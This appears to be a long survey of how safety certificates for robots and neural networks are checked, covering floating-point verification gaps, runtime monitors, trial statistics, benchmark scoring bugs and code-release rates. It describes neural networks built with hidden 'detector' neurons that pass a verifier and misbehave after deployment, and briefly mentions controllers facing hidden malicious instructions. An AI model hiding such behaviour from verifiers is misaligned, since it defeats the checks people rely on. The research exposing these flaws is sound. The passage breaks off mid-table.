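Computers keep only a fixed number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result, which never happens with real numbers. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. If a program starts with 16,777,216 and adds 1 twice, each sum rounds back to 16,777,216, but if it adds the two 1s together first, it gets 16,777,218.

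*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) applies this to neural network verifiers. A verifier may correctly bound the output that a network would have in exact arithmetic, yet fail to bound the deployed network's output. If the verifier uses interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, its interval is certain to contain the deployed result only if it adds the terms in the same order as the deployed network. In the example, a verifier that adds the 1s first makes no rounding error, so its interval contains only 16,777,218, but a network that adds them last outputs 16,777,216.

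To be safe, a verifier could account for every possible order of addition, but the number of orders grows extremely fast with the number of terms. Checking only the sorted order is not enough, because adding the terms from largest to smallest does not always give the lowest possible result.

To exploit this weakness, the researchers built networks with "detector" neurons, which compute such a sum and so take different values on different computers. A detector can stay inactive under the verifier's arithmetic and trigger bad behaviour after deployment. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Because the researchers sabotaged the networks on purpose, the results show that false certificates are possible but give little evidence of how often they occur by accident. The paper offers no repaired verifier, but it identifies the information about the deployed network that a sound one would need,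 namely a fixed order of operations, the precision and the rounding mode.

Developers seldom record these things. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* calls the resulting problem the implementation gap. Verifiers check a network in the ONNX file format, often after an unverified conversion, and researchers assume that the result also holds for the original program. An ONNX file does not fix the order of operations. The software that runs it may merge layers to save time, split a sum between processor cores, or choose a different algorithm for the same layer from one run to the next. One study the paper cites found a 6% difference in accuracy across a whole image-recognition pipeline, although camera noise and image processing also contributed.

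To notice a gap between the verified model and the running robot, a reader needs the exact weights in the format the robot uses, the versions of the software libraries and compiler, the processor model and the settings for parallel execution. A file of test inputs, with the robot's outputs recorded to the last digit, is also very useful, because if a rerun gives different last digits, the reader's computer is not doing the same calculation as the robot's.

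### When rounding is large enough to matter

Rounding errors are normally tiny, so a certificate with some slack might still hold despite them. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on a certifier that other researchers had formally verified, though their proof covers only networks that compute in exact arithmetic. The certifier certifies that the network gives the same answer for every image within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a given image. For each rival class, let $m$ be the margin, the winning class's score minus the rival's, and let $L$ be an upper bound on how fast that margin can change as the image changes. The certifier accepts the image if $m > L\varepsilon$ for every rival.

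With ordinary networks, Murray searched the usual distances and found no false certificates. They appeared only at distances of about two millionths or less, far too small to matter in practice. Murray then added one million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer and adjusted the next layer to subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost entirely cancel. But near one million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are a sixteenth apart, so rounding errors become large compared with the differences between scores.

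The altered network still recognised 98.33% of handwritten digits, against 98.40% before, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of the approved images, Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently. The same change to a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued. Anyone with the published weights could spot the suspicious constants at once, but a reader with only the accuracy figures and certificates could not detect them.

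Murray's repair adds two allowances for rounding to the test:

$$\hat m(x) - L\varepsilon - E_{\text{ctr}} - E_{\text{ball}} > 0.$$

Here $\hat m(x)$ is the margin the computer calculates, $E_{\text{ctr}}$ bounds its rounding error, and $E_{\text{ball}}$ bounds the rounding error at every other input within $\varepsilon$. Both bounds are necessary because $L$ applies only to the exact network, so we have to convert the computed margin to the exact one before applying $L$, then convert back at the neighbouring input. If $\hat m$ is 0.50, $L\varepsilon$ is 0.45 and each error bound is 0.03, the image passes the old test by 0.05 but fails the new one by 0.01.

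The allowances hold for any order of addition within a layer, which solves the ordering problem for the networks they cover. The new test rejected every false certificate Murray had found. It reduced the share of certified images only slightly on handwritten digits, from 95.74% to 95.50%. On CIFAR-10 the share fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, and extra measurements before deployment raised it only to 32.95%.

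Some assumptions remain. Murray did not run the networks in the machine learning library TensorFlow because it replaces extremely small numbers with zero, a step that the machine-checked version of the theory does not cover. A reader who has the weights but doesn't know which library the system runs on can't tell whether the theorem applies. The certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. A neural barrier function would also need its own rounding allowances, for its gradient as well as its value.

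### Time steps, sensors and brakes

A control barrier function's inequality must hold at every instant, but a digital controller holds each command until its next step. The robot that approaches a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s² needs 2 m to stop, so if it is 2.1 m away, $h=0.1$. With $\alpha(h)=20h$, the inequality allows $h$ to fall at a rate of 2, so the robot may coast. If the controller next updates 0.1 s later, the robot is 1.9 m from the wall and can no longer stop in time. Even at full braking, it hits the wall at about 0.45 m/s, although the command to coast satisfied the inequality when the controller chose it.

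An artifact should state the controller's period and the longest measured delay, not just the average delay. It should also include logs that timestamp every sensor reading and command, because logging only once per control step can hide what happens between steps.

Sensing errors are harder to find in a log. If the robot is 2 m from the wall but its distance sensor reads 10 cm too high and its speed sensor 5% too low, the controller calculates $h$ as about 0.3 when the true value is zero. A log of $h$ would contain the same error, so the robot would appear safer than it was. A reader needs the assumed limits on sensor error, the calibration data and, for at least some runs, measurements from a separate instrument such as motion-capture cameras.

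For actuators, the log must contain both the commands and the acceleration the robot achieved, because a robot with a weak brake receives the same commands as one with a good brake. Preferably, the log also records the load and the type of floor. If the certificate assumes a limit on disturbances, the artifact should include the measurements behind that limit.

### A controller compiled with its proof

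Developers can close some of these gaps by proof. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) turns a verified model of a robot into a verified program that runs on the robot. An earlier tool, ModelPlex, could derive run-time checks from a safety proof, but those checks used real arithmetic, so no computer could execute them without error (*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2019).

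In the main example, a robot drives towards an obstacle at distance $d$. Its top speed is $V$, and its controller runs at least once every $\varepsilon$ seconds. The robot may drive only if $d\ge \varepsilon V$, because it cannot then reach the obstacle before the next check. If $V$ is 0.5 m/s and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 s, the robot must be at least 5 cm away. Any program, however unreliable, may propose a speed. A monitor accepts the proposal if the robot has enough room and the speed is between 0 and $V$. Otherwise it sets the speed to zero.

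The monitor calculates with intervals of 32-bit whole numbers and always rounds outwards, so its check for enough room can return yes, no or unknown. If the result is unknown, the robot stops. Bohrer and colleagues proved that whenever the interval calculation returns yes, the answer in real arithmetic is also yes. A verified compiler then translates the monitor into machine code. A separate checker, whose logic they also proved sound, took 6.5 seconds to recheck the safety proof for the example.

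This closes the gaps caused by rounding and by translation from model to code, and it includes the controller's delay in the model. A second monitor tests the assumptions about the physical world by checking that the time $t$ since the last command is at most $\varepsilon$, and that $d\ge v(\varepsilon-t)$, where $v$ is the current speed command. If either check fails, the program raises an alarm and hands control to recovery code that has no guarantee.

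The proof also assumes that the sensor driver returns the true distance, and the model lets the robot change speed instantly. Bohrer and colleagues justify the second assumption by noting that their robot is slow relative to its braking power. The assumption would be badly wrong for a robot that drives at 0.5 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s², which rolls another 12.5 cm after the stop command. The second monitor would not detect the problem in time, because $v$ is zero in the model after a stop command, so the check becomes $d\ge 0$, which holds until the robot reaches the obstacle.

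The trusted base includes the core programs of two proof assistants (about 12,000 lines in total), an arithmetic solver and a hand-written parser. According to *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, the project continued with a safety net for robots that follow waypoints (2019), then a new mathematical foundation that supports more kinds of model.

### Evidence for each action

VeriPhy trusts whatever supplies the distance to the obstacle, which on a self-driving car may be a large neural network. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) is designed to remove the car's perception software from the trusted base. The main controller must justify each action with a certificate, which a small monitor checks before the action goes ahead.

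For driving straight, the certificate is a selection of points from a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Each point is evidence that the line from the sensor to that point is clear. In the design, the sensor signs its readings, so the controller can choose among them but not invent them. The monitor checks that every point lies beyond the car's stopping distance, that the points extend to the edges of the lane, and that the gaps between them are small enough. If these checks pass, no obstacle both wider and taller than the gaps is within the stopping distance.

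Jackson and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale race car, using confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. The controller discarded the points that came from confetti, and the monitor still accepted the certificate. When the researchers made the controller wrongly discard the points on a cable, the missing points left too wide a gap, and the monitor rejected the certificate. These tests show that the idea works but do not measure how often it fails.

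The monitor has 32 lines of code and the controller has 2,162, of which 2,064 belong to two general-purpose libraries. Jackson and colleagues proved the monitor correct by hand and used a solver to check the geometric argument for up to 100 points. The car ran an earlier version of the monitor that sorted the points itself, while the verified version expects the controller to sort them. Jackson and colleagues describe the two versions as functionally indistinguishable, which is plausible, but a reader needs both to confirm it.

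The certificate's claim is also limited. A tall, thin pole can fit between the points, and the monitor cannot tell a paper bag from a rock. The sensors, low-level controls and brakes are still in the trusted base, so the certificate assumes that they work correctly.

### A robot that believes it has stopped

Certified control requires the controller to produce evidence, which existing robot software generally doesn't do. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) uses a more conventional monitor, which reads the sensor itself and can override an unverified controller. The example is a four-wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. It runs ROS, a widely used collection of robot software, and must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm.

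A short program monitors the LiDAR readings and requests a stop when an obstacle is too close. A second program passes speed commands from the navigation software to the wheels, but replaces them with zero after a stop request. Benjumea and colleagues verified each program with a different tool.

For the first program, a model checker, which explores every possible behaviour, established that whenever the program believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes that it has stopped. "Eventually" had to replace "immediately" because the tool cannot express deadlines. The word "believes" weakens the result much further. Right after sending the stop request, the program itself adds the belief that it has stopped, so the property would hold even if the wheels kept turning.

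The property may also be trivially true. The paper prints an abridged version of the simulated environment used for this check, which supplies the belief "stopped" at random but never supplies "too close". If the full version doesn't supply it either, the situation the property describes never arises. The code is public, so a reader can check the full version.

The second program is in Python, but the proof is about a model of it that the researchers wrote in another language, Dafny. They say the robot starts moving again when stop requests cease, but in the Dafny model only an explicit message can cancel a request. If the Python program has a timeout that the model lacks, a lost connection to the first program could set the robot moving towards the obstacle.

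The released code also compares the LiDAR's shortest reading with 5 cm. A LiDAR measures distance from the sensor, not from the robot's bumper, so the comparison matches the requirement only if some other step corrects for the sensor's position. Even then, a robot that brakes at 1 m/s² can stop within 5 cm only from speeds below about 0.3 m/s.

In the laboratory, the researchers moved cones and barrels while the robot drove, and it stopped every time it detected one within the threshold. These tests are better evidence about the physical robot than the formal property is, but the researchers report no stopping distances or delays, so a reader cannot judge the margin. They acknowledge that the verification leaves out sensing errors, message delays and actuator faults. The monitor also shares a computer and a LiDAR with the navigation software it supervises, and the operating system they both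 run on is not approved under industrial safety standards. Because the model, the code and the assumptions are all public, outsiders can find and investigate such weaknesses.

### Repairing a certificate from its violations

In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) study systems whose equations are unknown. A verifier needs those equations, but a monitor can still observe the certificate as the system runs. Their monitor follows a neural controller and its barrier function $B$ through many simulated runs and collects every state where the barrier conditions seem to fail. They then retrain both networks on those states.

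The monitor cannot observe the rate of change of $B$ directly, so it estimates it from consecutive samples:

$$\frac{B(x_{n+1})-B(x_n)}{t_{n+1}-t_n}.$$

The error in this estimate shrinks with the time between samples, which was 0.1 s in the experiments.

In one experiment, a delivery drone flew among 1,024 others. The table gives averages over 50 new runs. For comparison, Yu and colleagues also retrained the controller using only the unsafe states it had reached.

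| Share of time | Before repair | Retrained on unsafe states only | Retrained on certificate violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside unsafe states | 93.99% | 96.61% | 99.13% |
| Inside the claimed safe set | 87.03% | – | 100.00% |
| Rate condition satisfied | 45.38% | – | 90.66% |

Monitoring the certificate as well as the controller clearly helped. But being safe 99.13% of the time still leaves about one second of a two-minute training run in an unsafe state. The repaired certificate is still not valid, since it failed its rate condition about 9% of the time. Its claimed safe set must also include unsafe states, because the drone never left that set but was sometimes in an unsafe state.

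Yu and colleagues say that the method does not guarantee a correct result, so a reader should treat a repaired certificate as a new candidate and ask for the weights before and after the repair, the violating states and the random seeds. The paper says in one place that a second monitor, which predicts violations, warns when the predicted time falls below a threshold, and in another that it warns when the time exceeds the threshold. The text does not settle which rule produced the published results, so a reader should also ask for the code.

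### Detecting a failure or preventing it

Yu and colleagues' monitor only observes, so it can report a violation but cannot prevent one. An alarm from such a monitor can refute a certificate if the violation is larger than the measurement error. The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence, because the monitor checks only the states the robot visited and depends on the robot's own sensors.

The monitors in VeriPhy and certified control block a command before it reaches the wheels. This can make a guarantee auditable even if the main controller is secret or too complicated to verify. The reader then needs the monitor's code, a proof that every command it accepts is safe, and a proof that the fallback is safe. The physical assumptions still need separate evidence.

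Stopping is often the fallback, but it is not always safe. Benjumea and colleagues point out that their robot might stop beside a hazard, and a drone cannot safely switch off its motors in flight.

A log from either kind of monitor should record the raw readings, their times, the proposed and executed commands, the thresholds and the software version, so that the reader can recalculate each "safe" or "unsafe" verdict instead of having to trust the monitor. The log should also count the interventions, because a robot that relies heavily on its monitor has little protection left if the monitor fails. In simulation, the Safe-ROS monitor had to stop the robot so often that Benjumea and colleagues adjusted the navigation software, and the monitor still intervened several times afterwards.

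## Robot trials and reproducible safety benchmarks

A robot's log shows what happened on one run. Estimating how often the robot fails requires many runs under stated conditions. If the testers publish every outcome, an outside reader can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate, but that limit is unreliable if the trials break its assumptions.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a robot fails each trial with the same unknown probability $p$, independently of the other trials. The chance that it completes $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. A high failure rate makes a long clean record unlikely, so after a clean record we can rule out every $p$ for which this chance is below 5%. The largest $p$ that remains satisfies $(1-p)^n=0.05$, which gives

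$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

After 100 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 2.95%, or about one failure in 34 runs. A single failure in those 100 trials raises the limit to about 4.7%. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of the limit. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 runs takes about 2,995 trials without a failure.

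If a robot passes 100 trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is at most 2.95%, because a robot with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. The 95% describes how reliable the method is, not the probability that this particular robot's failure rate is within the bound.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. A hundred runs of a deterministic simulator from the same starting state count as one trial, because every run is identical.

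The conditions must also stay fixed. If the developers change the controller after the fiftieth trial, only the remaining 50 trials apply to the new version, and 50 clean trials give an upper limit of 5.8% on the failure rate.

Developers must decide in advance when to stop testing. A team that keeps going until it has 100 clean trials in a row will eventually get them with any robot that sometimes succeeds. A robot that fails 5% of the time needs about 3,360 trials on average. If the team publishes only the last 100, a reader will calculate an upper limit of 2.95% on the failure rate, which is below the true 5%.

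To recompute the bound, a reader needs the definition of a failure, the planned number of trials, the stopping rule, the software version, the test conditions and a list of every trial, including any the team aborted or excluded.

### Choosing a setting and certifying it

Using the same trials to choose a setting and to certify it, as developers often want to do, raises the risk of certifying an unsafe one. Suppose they test 20 settings that are all slightly too dangerous, and each independently has a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 64%.

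Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, test settings in a fixed order so that trying more of them does not raise the chance of a false certificate. Their filter uses barrier functions to correct a learned controller's commands in simulation, with a safety margin to allow for errors in its model of the robot. They list the candidate margins in advance, test each in turn on fresh episodes (complete runs of a task) until one fails, and deploy the last one that passed. An unsafe margin can be deployed only if the first unsafe one on the list passes its test, so the chance of a false certificate is no higher than for a single test. With the filter added, 114 of 120 controllers trained by other methods earned a certificate, compared with 78 without it.

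Kushwaha and Biron certify whole episodes because the usual way of setting the margin had failed. Developers normally choose a margin that covers the model's error on 95% of the steps in recorded data. When other controllers flew the simulated drones, margins chosen this way covered as few as 3% of steps. The recorded commands had depended almost entirely on the drone's state, so the model could not separate the motors' effect from everything else, and it got the direction of one motor's effect wrong. Recording new data with much more random variation in the commands raised coverage to between 88% and 96%.

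A drone that stays far from its limits can avoid violations even when coverage is poor and its margin is inaccurate. Episodes without violations are therefore evidence of how the drone behaves in the test conditions, but they don't show that the model behind its certificate is accurate.

### Certificates tested against a known answer

Nobody knows a real robot's true failure rate, so nobody can check directly whether a statistical certificate for it is correct. In a small artificial world, a program can calculate the true rate exactly. In October 2026, Baheri and Wei tested their certification method in such a world (*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates*, 2026). The method is for software agents that issue commands such as "delete", but the main test uses a grid that could equally represent a robot in a room. The agent starts in one corner of a 7 by 7 grid and has 16 moves to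 reach the opposite corner. The nine central squares are unsafe, and each move slips with probability 0.16.

The method uses logs of past runs to estimate the probability of each outcome for every square and move, with a margin of error. It then calculates the highest risk that any controller could cause under any probabilities within those margins, and forbids moves until that risk is at most 10%. The resulting certificate covers every controller that keeps to the permitted moves. It should be correct for at least 95% of the datasets that chance might produce.

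To test the 95% claim, Baheri and Wei drew 100 fresh datasets, built a new certificate from each and compared it with the exact worst-case risk. All 100 certificates were correct, both with 2,500 logged runs per dataset and with 12,000. By the same zero-failure bound, the method fails on at most 2.95% of datasets from this grid, with 95% confidence. That is within the 5% the claim allows, which 50 datasets would have been too few to show.

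The certificates were also very cautious. With 12,000 runs per dataset, the average certified risk was 7.4%, while the average true worst-case risk was 0.8%. This is partly because Baheri and Wei decide how many outcomes to use for each square and move before seeing any data, and discard any extra outcomes. If they used them all, the sample sizes would depend on earlier outcomes, and their error formula would no longer apply. In one example, the filter forbade 50.5% of the available moves, but would have forbidden 25.5% if it could have used all the data.

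Another experiment by Baheri and Wei shows that one controller's clean record can reveal little about a different controller. They logged 4,000 runs of a competent agent in a simulated file system, and it never took a harmful route. The zero-failure bound limits this agent's failure rate to 0.075%. A simpler method, which treated the logged frequencies as exact, certified zero risk for every controller, but an adversarial controller then caused harm with a probability of 1.00. Baheri and Wei's method assumes the worst about any action missing from the logs, and under its filter the adversarial controller caused no harm. This protection requires the engineer to supply a complete list of each action's possible outcomes.

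Seven controllers, six of them based on language models, then ran behind the same filter for 150 episodes each. No episode ended unsafely, so the upper limit on the rate of unsafe episodes is 2% for each controller and 0.29% for their average. An average of 0.29% is still compatible with one controller that fails 2% of the time and six that never fail. The limits also depend on how often the controllers were attacked. Only 39 of each controller's 150 episodes contained a hidden malicious instruction, so the upper limit for episodes with an attack is 7.4% per controller.

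### A leaderboard that penalised success

All these calculations depend on someone being able to recognise a failure. Many benchmarks leave this to a scoring program, which may have bugs. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (Jiang, November 2026) audits the scoring program of VLA-Arena, a public leaderboard for vision-language-action models. These models are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. The leaderboard lists each model's success rate and average safety cost. An event such as an object falling adds 10 points to the cost of an episode, and readers take a lower cost to mean a safer model.

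In July 2026, the maintainers rewrote the scoring program and labelled the change a "non-breaking" bug fix. Jiang tested both versions on a simulated robot that never moves. The old version reported a fall in 1,352 of 1,560 checks on teapots and in all 1,950 checks on objects in scenes with static obstacles. The new version reported none in 5,720 checks.

The old version decided whether an object had fallen by comparing its position and angle with stored values, but those values were wrong. In scenes with moving obstacles, the software saved a random starting pose, then loaded a different scene without updating the record, so the angles of many untouched teapots didn't match it. A second bug, in the order of the numbers that describe a rotation, lowered the fall threshold from about 29° to 11°. In the static scenes, the stored height was about 7 cm too high, and any drop of more than 5 cm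 counted as a fall.

The old version gave penalties for falls only when the robot completed its task, so a model that succeeded more often received more false penalties. Jiang scored the same recorded episodes from two models, π0 and SmolVLA, with both versions.

| Model | Episodes | Success rate | Average cost, old version | Average cost, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 500 | 89% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
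| SmolVLA | 600 | 36% | 3.9 | 15.3 |

The ranking reversed even though the robots' movements were identical. Without the penalties for falls, the old version's scores for the two models would have differed by only 0.15. The new ranking is not a reliable guide to safety either, because nearly all of the gap comes from failed episodes, which run until the time limit and can be penalized for contact at every step. Jiang accepts neither version as a validated measure of safety.

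The 1,100 episodes also cover only five starting scenes. The reversal is certain for these recordings, but if we treat the five scenes as a random sample of possible scenes, neither gap is statistically significant at the 5% level.

A reader could have spotted signs of the old version in the published scores alone. On one group of tasks, another bug in that version made the safety cost exactly ten times the success rate, and 26 of the 30 leaderboard entries fit this pattern. This is strong evidence, though not proof, that those entries came from the old version. When Jiang checked, the installable package and 14 of the project's 18 public copies still contained the faulty test for falls.

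### Plans fixed before the data

Jiang froze a plan before each confirmatory test and recorded its hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. In one plan, Jiang predicted the false charges on a second level from the charges to the motionless robot and each model's number of successes. For three models, the actual charges were 1.02 to 1.07 times the prediction. The plan allowed any ratio from 0.8 to 1.25, but the scoring rules made a ratio above about 1.17 impossible, so only a ratio below 0.8 could have refuted the prediction.

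The record of plans includes the disappointing results. Of five confident forecasts about which of two models would have the higher cost, two came true and three remained unresolved. Jiang had planned to ask people whether the events that added to the cost looked unsafe, but used two copies of an AI model instead, and the main result was inconclusive. Jiang also discloses that the fault in the fall check was found during an investigation of earlier results, not by a test planned to find it.

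An auditor who had not seen the analysis code recomputed the reported numbers from the individual records, using separately written scripts. The results matched, apart from small random differences in some error ranges and one count that needed the full run history. This protects well against mistakes in the analysis, but not against mistakes in the records. Jiang does not name the auditor, and the freeze times come from Jiang's own software. Depositing the hashes publicly before the tests would have given outsiders better evidence. Jiang has promised to release the code, plans and episode records, which would let others repeat the recomputation.

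### Records without the system behind them

Zheng and colleagues, whose planner brings robots to rest inside a goal region, also describe their artifact in a November 2026 paper. They ran 260 tasks with 11 planner settings, two goal sizes and two time limits, for a total of 11,440 jobs. In the main comparison, each planner had 15 seconds to find a certified route that stops within 5 cm of the goal. The new planner succeeded on 61 of 139 tasks, while a simpler version that did not repair failed stopping manoeuvres or reuse repeated calculations succeeded on 44.

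The jobs produced 1,735 certificates, and the verifier accepted all of them when Zheng and colleagues replayed them later. The researchers count four as failures because they arrived after the deadline. Four cases hardly affect the results, but a strict rule prevents researchers from making exceptions that favour their own method. Including rechecking in the time limit has a larger effect. In a separate development experiment, the best variant certified 63 of 139 tasks within 15 seconds, but only 55 when that limit also covered rechecking the certificate.

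The artifact contains a record of every job and episode, scripts that recount the results, the data behind the figures and a list that links each claim to its evidence. A reader can use these to reproduce all the totals. Rebuilding the experiment would also require the task geometry, the error parameters, the planner and verifier, the certificates, the full trajectories and the controller settings, and Zheng and colleagues say the artifact does not contain all of these. A reader can therefore confirm that 61 records are marked "certified", but may be unable to check whether the 61 certificates are valid.

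The records also include 1,420 simulated driving episodes. On 28 tasks from floor plans, with no added disturbances, a controller that followed the certified routes had no collisions in 140 episodes. However, only 18 of the tasks had a certificate, and the controller reached its goal in exactly 90 episodes, five for each of those 18 tasks, so it probably had no route to follow in the other 50. The 90 episodes give an upper limit of 3.3% on the collision rate, compared with the 2.1% that all 140 would suggest. Even 3.3% is optimistic, because the five episodes for each task use the same map with different random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices). If the map largely decides the outcome, there are only 18 independent trials, and the limit is 15%.

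A rival navigation system scored zero under the strict definition of success in all four test conditions. Zheng and colleagues rightly say that these zeros do not show that the rival is bad at stopping, because its recordings could end too soon to show whether the robot had come to rest. Under a looser definition, the rival succeeded in 38 of the 140 undisturbed floor-plan episodes.

### What a benchmark has to keep fixed

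*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) was designed to let control engineers and machine learning researchers compare their methods on the same tests. Its first version simulated a cart balancing a pole, a drone that moves only up and down, and a drone that moves in a vertical plane. The controller must either hold a position or follow a path. The software provides the equations of motion and the safety constraints as formulas, so methods that need a model can all use the same one. It can also repeat disturbances, such as gusts of wind or sensor noise. A configuration file records the settings, and a separate branch of the code preserved the version used for the paper.

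Yuan and colleagues chose simulation so that more researchers could take part. The software also runs 10 to 20 times faster than real life, which makes large numbers of trials practical. At 10 seconds each, 2,995 trials would take more than eight hours on a real robot, not counting the time to reset it, but less than an hour in simulation.

The safe-control-gym benchmark has changed since 2021. *Recent Releases of safe-control-gym*, on ecosyste.ms, lists version 1.0.0 as the latest, alongside separate releases that preserve the code for two journal articles. ecosyste.ms also shows 144 forks, which are copies that other people can modify. Kushwaha and Biron's tasks include a drone that moves in three dimensions, which the 2021 version did not have. If researchers write only "we used safe-control-gym", readers therefore can't tell exactly which test they used.

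Authors can also make mistakes when setting up a benchmark. Kushwaha and Biron audited an earlier version of their own study, corrected the benchmark setup and the learning method, and repeated every experiment. They then listed the earlier claims that the new results do not support.

Version numbers help readers avoid comparing results from different tests. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* (2026) report that in April 2026 the maintainers of Gymnasium, a widely used collection of test environments, found that a feature of the "Taxi" task did not behave as documented. They fixed it and renamed the task "v4", so readers can distinguish its scores from those of older versions. VLA-Arena's maintainers gave no such signal, although its scores from before and after July 2026 were not comparable.

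Using the same version and random seed may not reproduce a run. On one VLA-Arena level, Jiang ran the old and new versions with the same seeds, and only 121 of 600 SmolVLA episodes had the same sequence of actions. Jiang did not find the cause. Replays on a different type of processor also failed to match exactly, and the cost of another model depended on which graphics card ran it. Authors should therefore publish the recorded actions, states and scoring events as well as the seeds, so that readers can apply a corrected scoring program to the original episodes.

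Physical trials are harder to repeat than simulated ones because a random seed can't reproduce them. The robot's battery drains, its wheels wear and someone has to reposition the obstacles by hand. Another laboratory can only run new trials under similar conditions and compare the failure rates, which is a weak test unless there are many trials. Suppose one laboratory sees no failures in 100 trials and another sees three in 100. If both robots are equally reliable, all three failures will fall in the same laboratory about 25% of the time.

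### A benchmark that scores proofs

*BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) counts a method as successful only if a solver verifies its barrier certificate. The benchmark has 100 systems with one to eight state coordinates, and in 68 of them the method must also find a controller. Taheri and colleagues had language models propose certificates and tested each proposal on 5,000 sampled states. They sent any proposal that passed to one of three solvers, and they report the solvers' exact version numbers.

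One of their certificates is simple enough to check by hand. The system moves in steps, and its equations simplify to

$$x_1^+=-0.01\,x_2,\qquad x_2^+=0.01\,x_1.$$

The certificate is $B=x_1^2+x_2^2-0.5$. It must be at most zero at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state, and it must never increase from one step to the next. The starting state farthest from the origin is $(0.4,\,0.55)$, where $B=-0.0375$. The unsafe state nearest to the origin is $(0.45,\,0.6)$, where $B=0.0625$. Each step multiplies $x_1^2+x_2^2$ by 0.0001, so $B$ never increases. All three conditions hold, so the system can never reach an unsafe state.

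With Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from 2025, Taheri and colleagues' full method solved 90 of the 100 problems, compared with 41 when they gave the model a single prompt. With ChatGPT-4o, the full method solved 46 and the single prompt 17. An outsider may struggle to reproduce these counts because a language model can give different answers on each run. The order of the problems may also matter, since the method reuses earlier solutions. But a reader can check each certificate without the language model. Where the method replaced a complicated function with a Taylor approximation before calling the solver, the reader should also check that the software accounted for the approximation error.

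### What a benchmark adds to a proof

Good performance on test cases that researchers chose by hand guarantees nothing elsewhere, which is a common objection to benchmarks. If researchers instead draw the cases at random from a population they have described, the zero-failure bound gives a guarantee for that population, but only for its overall failure rate. Suppose a robot crashes every time in one kind of scene, which makes up 1% of the population, and never crashes elsewhere. Its overall failure rate is 1%, but a customer whose building is full of such scenes will see it crash constantly. Conditions can also change in ways the test set never covered, as when Kim's simulated robot began to collide after its speed limit rose.

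A proof covers every state that meets its assumptions, which no number of trials can do, but trials can show whether the running system meets those assumptions. When Zheng and colleagues added disturbances to the floor-plan episodes, the controller that followed their certified routes collided twice, both times on the same task. The verifier had accepted the certificate for that task, but the theorem did not apply to the controller because it followed only the extracted route and left out other instructions in the certified plan. Rechecking the proof could not have revealed this, because the fault was in the controller.

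## Surveys of released code and unreported failures

Outside readers can run the checks described so far only if authors publish the necessary material. The great majority of robotics and control conference papers up to 2021 did not even include a link to code. Failures are harder to count because few people publish them, but a short calculation shows how much leaving them out can distort the evidence.

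### How many papers come with code

Zhou, Brunke and colleagues (2023), in *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?*, wrote a program that searched for code links in papers published at three leading conferences from 2016 to 2021. At NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, the share of papers with code rose from 27.6% in 2016 to over 60% from 2019 onwards. By 2021 the share was almost 5% at ICRA, the main robotics conference, and 2.6% at CDC, the main control conference.

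NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, and the share of its papers with released code rose by about 20 percentage points that year. ICRA and CDC did not explicitly ask authors for code. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the checklist worked, which is plausible, but the timing alone can't prove it.

The program searched NeurIPS more thoroughly than ICRA and CDC. For NeurIPS it searched the full text of each paper, then checked an index of papers with code, and for 2021 it used a form on which authors had declared their code. For ICRA and CDC it searched only each paper's page in IEEE's online library, so it probably missed more released code. Zhou and colleagues estimated their error at 4.7 percentage points by comparing their NeurIPS count with someone else's, so that figure doesn't apply to the other two conferences.

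An older count nevertheless suggests that the gap was real. Cervera (2018), in *Try to Start It! The Challenge of Reusing Code in Robotics Research*, searched the full text of about 800 papers from ICRA 2017 for the names of four code-hosting sites. He kept 30 papers and excluded eight others, mostly because they offered datasets or large hardware platforms or used a less common site. All 38 together make up less than 5% of the conference's papers.

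*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) found code for 38 of 182 papers (20.9%) from special sessions at CDC between 2016 and 2025. That is eight times the 2.6% for CDC as a whole in 2021, but the two figures measure different things. The organisers invited these sessions on a single topic, learning-based control, where most work already involves a lot of programming. The 182 papers are also a small part of the conference, which accepted 1,097 papers in 2021 alone. The 20.9% is an average over the decade, so it isn't the current rate even for these sessions.

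The counting method differs too. Schoellig and colleagues looked for links in abstracts, then searched GitHub for projects whose description cites the paper's preprint. This can find code released years later, but it misses links that appear only in the body of a paper. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, searched the full text of papers from three machine learning conferences in 2024 and found code for about half of them. An earlier study that read only the abstracts had found code for 20%. The true share in the CDC sessions may therefore be well above 20.9%. To find out whether control engineers now share more code, someone would have to apply one method to every CDC paper, year by year.

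### Links that lead nowhere

Readers also can't tell much from a link about what they will find there. Hicsonmez and colleagues followed the links in papers from five machine learning and computer vision conferences between 2021 and 2025, and had a language model inspect what they downloaded. Summing their per-conference results gives these totals.

| What they found | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
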